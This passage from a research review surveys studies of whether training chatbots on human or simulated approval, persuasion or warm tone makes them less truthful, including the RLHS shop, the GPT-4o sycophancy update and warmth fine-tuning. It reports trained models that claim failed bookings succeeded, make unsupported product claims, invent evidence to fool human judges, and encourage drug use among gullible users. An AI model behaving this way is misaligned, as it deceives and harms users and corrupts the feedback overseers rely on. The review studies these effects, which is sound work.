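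In one comparison, a version of a model that had been through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version that had not. This fits the theory that optimisation turns a small preference into a habit, but it is only one pair of models.

The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is hard to interpret because the study did not control for length or emotional tone. The agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging or assured than the correcting ones, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to that. This is a weakness in a study of agreement, but it also means that emotional grip may have produced some of the gaps.

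Preferring the agreeing answer didn't always mean preferring a falsehood, because one published prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour and one template has the user suggest the correct answer. The researchers also asked for equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would write either kind without being told to.

### Real training runs

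The theorems about training assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an algorithm that reaches the ideal result. Wang and colleagues tested how well the covariance rule works without those conditions. They altered reward models to give more or less reward for features such as headings and lists, then trained a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) in 54 runs. Before the runs, they used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward to forecast how the model's answers would change.

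In the six altered versions analysed, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they were consistent across starting points. They also explained 82 per cent of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. So the rule works well in practice, at least for features that a program can count.

When training stopped after 200 steps, the features had moved about as far as a β between 40 and 50 would imply, far short of the 200 that the penalty allowed for. Even at β = 45, by the odds formula, a trait that added only 0.05 to the reward would go from 10 to about 51 per cent of answers, if the answers were otherwise alike. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model, but it suggests that real training can be strong enough to turn a barely detectable preference into a habit.

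Wang and colleagues had less success in forecasting whether the answers would get worse. They scored the answers with the original reward model and measured how far its scores exceeded those of stronger reward models, which were a better guide to quality. For the first 30 steps, their forecasts ranked the alterations almost perfectly by their effect on this excess. By step 200, the ranking had reversed. The ranking held for three ordinary upgrades, in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a better one. A reward model's initial preferences may therefore predict a chatbot's style well but its later quality poorly.

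*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes earlier runs of the same kind, in which the optimised reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. In one run those scores peaked at step 370 and did not fall significantly afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for distance from the starting model, which limited how far the answers could drift. The reward model overvalued bulleted key points, closing summaries and disclaimers, among other features. A disclaimer is nearly the opposite of a confident promise, so at least one habit that this reward encouraged would make an answer less gripping.

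## What happened to truthfulness when models were trained for approval

The fifth premise is that training on approval makes a model less accurate. Several teams have compared models before and after such training, and most found more false or misleading statements afterwards. But they mostly tested small models and usually used other models to simulate the people giving approval. The best-documented case with real users is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI published no accuracy figures for it. None of these tests measured accuracy on health questions.

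### A shop where only the chatbot knows the goods

The largest fall in truthfulness happened in a simulated shop, where Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) trained chatbots to advise customers choosing between three products, such as televisions. Customers could usually see the prices, but only the chatbot could see the features, so a customer who needed 8K resolution had to ask the chatbot.

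The approval came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and chose the better of two such conversations, all before finding out whether the product had the feature. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for the shop and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

As training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases got worse. The researchers scored a purchase as 1 if it was the cheapest product with the required feature, less if the customer overpaid, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and −1 if the product lacked the feature. Llama-2-7B's average score ended below zero, which is worse than if its customers had all bought nothing.

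In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same team examined what the trained chatbots told people, using 3,600 scenarios that varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often the chatbot told the customer that this product had the feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
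| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, these figures also show how reliable a yes was. Before the training, when Llama-3-8B told a customer that the product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73 per cent of the time. Afterwards the figure was 39 per cent, only slightly above the 33 per cent expected from picking scenarios at random. If "I don't know" counts as the right answer when the chatbot had no information, its accuracy fell from 71 to 44 per cent.

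False claims increased most when the chatbot knew nothing either way, which is discouraging for medical questions with uncertain answers.

### Whether the model still knew the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Lying is different, because a liar's statements still depend on the truth. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

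Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false, and r is the correlation between p and y across many statements. An index of 0 means the model's claims perfectly match its beliefs or perfectly contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means its claims and beliefs are unrelated.

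Suppose a model assigns half the products a 90 per cent chance of having the feature and the rest a 10 per cent chance. If it answers yes for the first half and no for the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also answers yes for four-fifths of the second half, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

To estimate p, the researchers asked the model the same question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each option. After training, the model asserted features much more often even when its multiple-choice answers gave them a low probability. The index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers attribute this more to the model no longer reporting the facts than to confusion about them.

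This is good evidence that the false claims didn't come simply from ignorance. But multiple-choice answers are also model output, so they are only indirect evidence of what the network represents. The product details were also in the chatbot's instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can stop passing on what a developer has just told it, but not what would happen to medical knowledge learned in pretraining.

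### Misleading people without flowery language

Liang and colleagues also had a language model search the answers for four forms of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is flowery language that adds nothing, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help". Paltering is misleading with true statements, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Unverified claims are confident assertions made without evidence.

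In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8 per cent, unverified claims by 55.6, empty rhetoric by 39.8 and weasel words by 26.8. The increases were much smaller elsewhere, at about 8 to 10 per cent on 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4 to 10 per cent on political questions. The labels are rather subjective. People who labelled a sample barely agreed, although the language model matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

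Empty rhetoric is the closest of the four to an emotionally gripping manner, and it had no measurable effect on how good the customers' purchases were. The harm came from paltering and unverified claims. Other things being equal, paltering lowered the purchase score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 after it. The shopping experiment is therefore better evidence that approval training rewards falsehood than that it rewards a gripping manner. Unverified claims may sound confident, but the researchers did not test whether the confidence or the false good news pleased the simulated customers.

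Training on immediate approval also produced a chatbot that misled real people. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Those who used the version trained on immediate approval rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they knew whether their purchase met the requirement, and the regret rate was 64 per cent. The other version was trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its first rating was 3.69, so the first ratings barely indicated which chatbot was misleading its customers.

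The researchers designed a situation in which falsely saying yes pleases the customer and nobody can catch the falsehood in time, so the penalty for a falsehood, in terms of the earlier calculations, was close to zero. The models they trained showed little sign of becoming dishonest in general, even though one made false claims about two-thirds of the unsuitable products. Liang and colleagues report worse results on three general test sets, but the changes on one of them, TrustLLM, were small. Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding invented content went from 0.44 to 0.43, and its sycophancy score from 0.685 to 0.700.

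### A disputed experiment with human judges

Simulated customers trained the shop's chatbots. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary preference-based training makes real people accept more wrong answers, even if the developers don't intend it.

In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests.

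The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs, with more pay for correct verdicts. Judges had three minutes and the full passage for each answer, or ten minutes for each program. They were more likely to approve of the trained models' work, although it was barely more often correct.

| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong work judged correct, before | Wrong work judged correct, after |
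|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models also invented evidence before training, but afterward their inventions were more believable and their arguments more consistent. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing partly because of statistics the model made up. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often.

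Even at face value, this result doesn't quite match the fifth premise, because accuracy did not improve but did not clearly fall either. In addition, the judges were deciding whether work was correct, so their approval was narrower than liking an answer.

There is also serious doubt about the experiment itself. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the code for the passage task cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

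The reward models never saw the passage and scored each argument knowing only the question and the two possible answers. So the chatbot usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward models had no good way to recognise it. Training could reward little besides sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98 per cent of questions.

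They then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original training had left it at about 50.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs only partly supports this. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text can explain why the chatbot didn't learn to answer correctly, but the small decline in the original experiment seems to have also depended on something else, such as the older model.

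They did not rerun the human study, the specialised reward model or the programming task, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. So nobody knows whether people would accept more of the repaired model's mistakes. A chatbot that is right 72 per cent of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong.

The original team replied that it had deliberately hidden the passage from the specialised reward model, to mimic people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. It also argued that common training software shortens inputs in the same way, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the leading ones can. It still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that others might define that differently. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper had not mentioned either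 choice.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model but less so about the chatbot. A developer may have to rely on raters who can't check an answer, but would rarely train a chatbot on questions it has no means of answering. The son's question about the cleanse falls between the original experiment and the repaired one. He lacks the facts, as the reward model did in the original, but a modern chatbot's pretraining data probably included them. The shop experiment also paired an informed chatbot with an uninformed rater, so it is the more relevant experiment despite its artificial customers.

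### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval can encourage deception. Carroll had already helped lead an experiment in which it did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing users. They started mainly with the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and further training. They saw similar problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

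In the clearest test of truthfulness, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. During training, the chatbot largely stopped mentioning it and began telling users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged them from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

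Other settings involved bad advice more than false statements. When users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them, it learned to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, another chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

Most people probably would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such encouragement and the rest rewarding sound advice. Background descriptions presented the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The trained chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and behaved normally with everyone else. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

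When users rate replies to their own messages, each message contains clues about the person giving the rating. If frightened users reward false hope and calmer users reward accuracy, training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to give each group what it rewards. Annotators usually rate replies to other people's messages, which contain no clues about the annotators, so training on their ratings can only favour what works on annotators in general.

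Such a change is easy to miss. If a chatbot misled all of the 2 per cent and nobody else, its average accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, and a test without clues that a user was susceptible would show no fall. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their models and often found little change after training, and none when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples during training improved some of these scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place.

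The researchers also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, using a second model to identify them. This stopped the booking chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot instead talked more users out of booking, which the second model was worse at recognising as a problem.

Simulated users gave all of these ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward bad advice, and they describe one setting, in which users have a good experience after doing something harmful, as unrealistic. We therefore can't tell from the study how many real people would reward such answers, but it shows that a chatbot can learn to mislead a small group whose members are recognisable from what they write.

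### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the closest thing to a test with real users. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act impulsively. These emotional effects make the episode more relevant to whether approval training rewards emotionally gripping falsehoods than most research on sycophancy is.

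The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives agreeing answers 0.3 less than correcting ones, while user ratings give them 0.5 more. If the ratings have a fifth of the total weight, the combined reward gap is

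0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14

and moderate training still makes agreement less common. If they have two-fifths, it is

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

and training starts to make agreement more common. The main reward has not changed, and it still favours correction, but it no longer decides the outcome.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, including those of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

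User approval served first as a reward in training and then as a reason for the release. This made it a poor check on the training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them should do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions for every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even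 if the A/B tests looked good.

The episode is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer with hundreds of millions of users, but weaker evidence that training on approval reduces accuracy. OpenAI had made several changes at once, and it describes the effect of the user ratings as likely, not certain. It had also adjusted the model's default personality, and a change of tone may itself affect accuracy. Neither account compares how often the old and new versions made false statements. The prepared tests covered subjects such as mathematics and coding. If their good results are reliable, any loss of accuracy was probably confined to the kinds of conversation they didn't include.

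### Training to persuade or to win an audience

Some researchers have trained models to change people's minds or to win customers, voters and readers. These goals overlap with approval but differ from it, because people can be persuaded by an argument they disliked or enjoy an answer that doesn't change their minds. A customer's preference for one sales pitch over another is much closer to ordinary approval, but the chatbot is writing an advertisement rather than answering a question. People expect an advertisement to be one-sided, and its writer has a reason to exaggerate even before any training on approval.

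In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

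In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This best-of-N selection, which targeted persuasion rather than approval, moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

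Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had the opposite effect on accuracy, raising the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, but it did not make the models clearly more persuasive. So learning from successful persuasion doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The false claims also don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Instructing the larger Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points without making it significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of including more information. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62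 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate.

The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values, and concentrating on information worked best. This counts against the idea that persuasion leads to falsehood mainly through emotional appeal. But these were political discussions, and people may respond more to emotion when they are frightened, as when asking a chatbot about a father's tumour.

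The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from a month before the sycophantic update, was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Both had instructions to persuade, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to show whether user approval contributed to the difference in accuracy.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers used one method that trained each model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred, and another that also trained it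 to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The paper's most striking result is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media. With the second method, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test on 1,024 news articles. In one example, a post said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78. The same training lowered Llama's share from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

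The results for sales and elections were more consistent. False or misleading product claims and election disinformation increased for both models with both methods. The largest rise in election disinformation was from 5.70 to 7.23 per cent. GPT-4o labelled the messages, and some of the numbers are so low that a few mistakes could affect the results. For example, the number of Qwen's pitches with misleading product claims rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13 with one method and 15 with the other.

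El and Zou checked one of the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). But more misleading pitches were not always more successful. Training Qwen with the first method increased its misleading claims by more than half, yet simulated customers chose its pitches over the original model's only 50.08 per cent of the time.

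## Whether a warm tone itself costs accuracy

Most of the experiments in which chatbots became less truthful rewarded them for pleasing or persuading people, without controlling how the chatbots did it. A falsehood may please people because it is good news or because it comes with sympathy. To find out whether warmth by itself leads to errors, researchers have to change only a model's tone. In the main attempt, the warmer models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher. Later work suggests that the fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the increase, and that some ways of being warm reduce accuracy much more than others.

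### Five models, before and after

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, call a model warm if its answers lead users to infer good intent, friendliness and sociability. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to sound like the user's closest friend without changing its meaning or facts. The rewritten answers had more empathy, reassurance and informal language, and used "we" more often.

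The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama on the rewritten answers. The models learned by imitating these examples, without any reward signal.

To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a score called SocioT. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after words such as "The stranger said". Texts that fit the friend better score higher. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

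Before and after the fine-tuning, each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The medical questions came from exams, but the researchers reworded them as if a worried relative were asking ("My brother, a 15-year-old…"). The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked.

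Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on the trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points after allowing for differences between models and tasks. The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, and the average relative increase was about 60 per cent.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax. A warmer model might call coughing an interesting response and add that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Someone who believed this might cough instead of calling an ambulance. The warmer model's answer is friendly and enthusiastic but wrong, and it isn't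 a case of agreeing with the user, because the question doesn't say that the user believes in coughing.

### Where the 10 to 30 points come from

The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* presents this range as the main result. The range is well above the average of 7.43. A breakdown in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), helps to explain the difference. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four sets of questions.

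| Model | Plain question | User states a false belief | User is sad | User is sad and states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b often lost 10 points or more, but the Llama models lost that much only when the user was sad. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost less than 10 points in all four columns.

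To make users seem sad, the researchers added a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to the question. On average, this widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Happiness and anger made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. Sadness widened the gap in only three of the five models, and narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

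When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Sycophancy doesn't explain all of this gap, because the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief. In the 2025 version, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the gap without a stated belief at 7.6 points across all the moods and situations they tested, so the false belief added about 3.4 points. When users stated a false belief and also made an emotional remark, the gap was 12.1 points. This combination is the closest to the case of the son who is frightened for his father and hopes that a cleanse will work.

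### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of maths problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Fine-tuning had apparently not damaged the other four models' general knowledge.

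Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which might make it more likely to repeat conspiracy theories. But the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Using other tests, Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that the same kind of warm rewriting made two of their four models easier to talk into harmful answers. Training on warm examples in which a calm assistant dealt with disagreeable users made all four harder to talk into such answers, so the effect on refusals depended on how the researchers built the warm data.

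The warm models' shorter answers could also explain some of their extra errors, because GPT-4o marked an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right answer. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. But an extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, errors still rose by 6.99 points.

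In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama-70b and Qwen-32b on a cold version of the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

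However, learning to give cold, direct answers might itself improve accuracy and so hide some damage from the fine-tuning. On plain questions in the 2025 version, Llama-70b was right 78 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 85 per cent after cold training and 74 per cent after warm training. The style of the training answers seems to have made a difference of almost 12 points, but we can't tell how much of that came from warmth lowering accuracy rather than coldness raising it.

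The last control left the models unchanged and instructed them to be warm. Their accuracy tended to fall, though by less than after fine-tuning and not in every case. The largest falls were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs. This shows that warmth can reduce accuracy without fine-tuning. But on plain questions in the 2025 version, the instruction lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by 4 points and raised Llama-70b's by 4.

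None of these controls accounts for how often the models declined to answer. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, except on the conspiracy questions, where they counted a refusal as correct. In the 2025 version, the original Llama models declined about 5 per cent of the medical questions, while the warm ones declined fewer than 1 per cent. If the originals declined the harder questions, the warm models were scored on a harder set. GPT-4o rarely declined in either version and still became less accurate, so refusals can't explain the whole effect.

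### A control with ordinary answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran the comparison missing from the cold control. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on either the original answers or warm versions of them. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the three models, in percentage points.

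| Test | After training on ordinary answers | After training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7 | −6 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 |
| Medical exam questions | −5 | −5 |
| Medical reasoning | −8 | −9 |

The models lost about as much accuracy with ordinary answers as with warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which consist of single questions with definite answers. A model that adapts to such conversations may get worse at answering such questions.

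This seriously challenges the idea that warmth caused the errors in the earlier study, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain why their results differ. Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as much material, counting repeats, and used twice the learning rate, so each step changed the model more. Heavier training may do more damage whatever the tone. Their models were also small, and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one that clearly lost general knowledge. The damage from fine-tuning might be much smaller in a model the size of GPT-4o.

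The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the questions about misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. Warm training might leave a model's knowledge intact but make it less likely to state that knowledge plainly in conversation. A multiple-choice test wouldn't detect this, because a model can't soften the truth much when it only chooses a letter.

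Shi and colleagues also could not learn much from their sycophancy test, because the original models already chose the user's opinion more than 93 per cent of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase agreement.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 4,803 examples closer to the tests. This time, warm training barely reduced accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical exam questions. The medical examples included practice questions for the same exam, but there was no such practice set for trivia or misconceptions, so practice doesn't explain the whole result. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn a warm style without losing knowledge.

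However, the models did not become as warm as in the first experiment. On a five-point scale for empathy in answers to mental-health questions, Llama went from 3.47 to 3.61, compared with 4.28 after warm training on the shared conversations. All three models also scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they stick to what they believe under pressure, such as a request for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. When the researchers instead matched the tone to the task, with a firm tone for correcting mistakes and a warm one for emotional support, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20.

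### Warmth, empathy and agreement

An answer can be warm and empathetic while disagreeing with what the son hopes, as in "I can hear how frightened you are, but a cleanse won't shrink the tumour." It can also agree with him without being warm or empathetic, as in "Yes, it will." And it can be warm without much empathy if it chats like an old friend but ignores his fear.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper by Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), proposes a rule for telling kindness from sycophancy. Under this rule, an answer is sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less sound, for example by leaving out a correction. Sympathy for the son meets at most the first two conditions. It becomes sycophancy if it replaces the information that the cleanse won't work.

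*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without disrupting the others. They didn't study empathy, but their result suggests that a model could stop endorsing falsehoods and still be pleasant.

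Shi and colleagues also tried several instructions on Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning it, so a mismatch in training data can't have affected these results. One instruction was to be deeply compassionate and make emotional connection the highest priority. Another, from the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, was to talk like the user's closest friend, in a relaxed and informal style. A third was to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate.

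| Instruction | Empathy (1 to 5) | Misconceptions | Medical exam questions | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and concise | 3.47 | 74% | 55% | 43% |
| Deeply compassionate | 4.69 | 68% | 52% | 34% |
| Closest friend | 4.67 | 58% | 43% | 22% |
| Accuracy first | 3.78 | 80% | 59% | 47% |

The compassionate and friendly instructions produced almost the same empathy score, but the friendly one lowered accuracy at least twice as much on all three tests. So the amount of empathy doesn't determine the loss. Acting like a close friend may bring in habits, such as casualness or loyalty, that compassion does not. The friendly instruction was also longer, and the extra text may have interfered with a small model's answers. The same instructions had much smaller effects on GPT-4o-mini's medical answers. The compassionate one reduced its accuracy on the exam questions by about 1 point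 and the friendly one by about 2.

Emotional intensity may also contribute to the problem. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity along two scales, from calm to excited and from unpleasant to pleasant. Raising excitement consistently made the model agree more with users' opinions, while raising pleasantness had a less consistent effect. If this holds for ordinary answers, an excited reply such as the one about coughing may be riskier than a calm, kind one.

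Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with SocioT, which scores how much an answer sounds like a friend talking, and human raters confirmed that their models sounded warmer. When Shi and colleagues tested SocioT on pairs of answers, it gave the higher score to the one people had rated more empathetic only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The finding by Ibrahim and colleagues is therefore mainly about friendliness and closeness, and may not apply to a doctor who shows sympathy professionally.

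### Why warmth might bring errors with it

One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people. People tell white lies and soften hard truths to spare each other's feelings, so warm language may often appear in human writing when the writer is trying not to contradict someone. A model that learns to write more warmly might also learn to avoid contradicting people.

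Research on a newer model makes this more plausible. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as love and fear, and showed that these patterns influence how sycophantic the model is. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the patterns come from pretraining, and later training changes when they become active. The "loving" pattern becomes more active when a user writes that everything is terrible. This shows how habits from human writing could affect the model's answers to unhappy users, though it doesn't mean that the model feels love. The researchers didn't test whether the pattern makes medical answers less accurate.

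Another possibility is that GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes into the rewritten examples, by dropping a qualification or blurring a correction while making an answer friendlier. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6 per cent of the full set could have been flawed.

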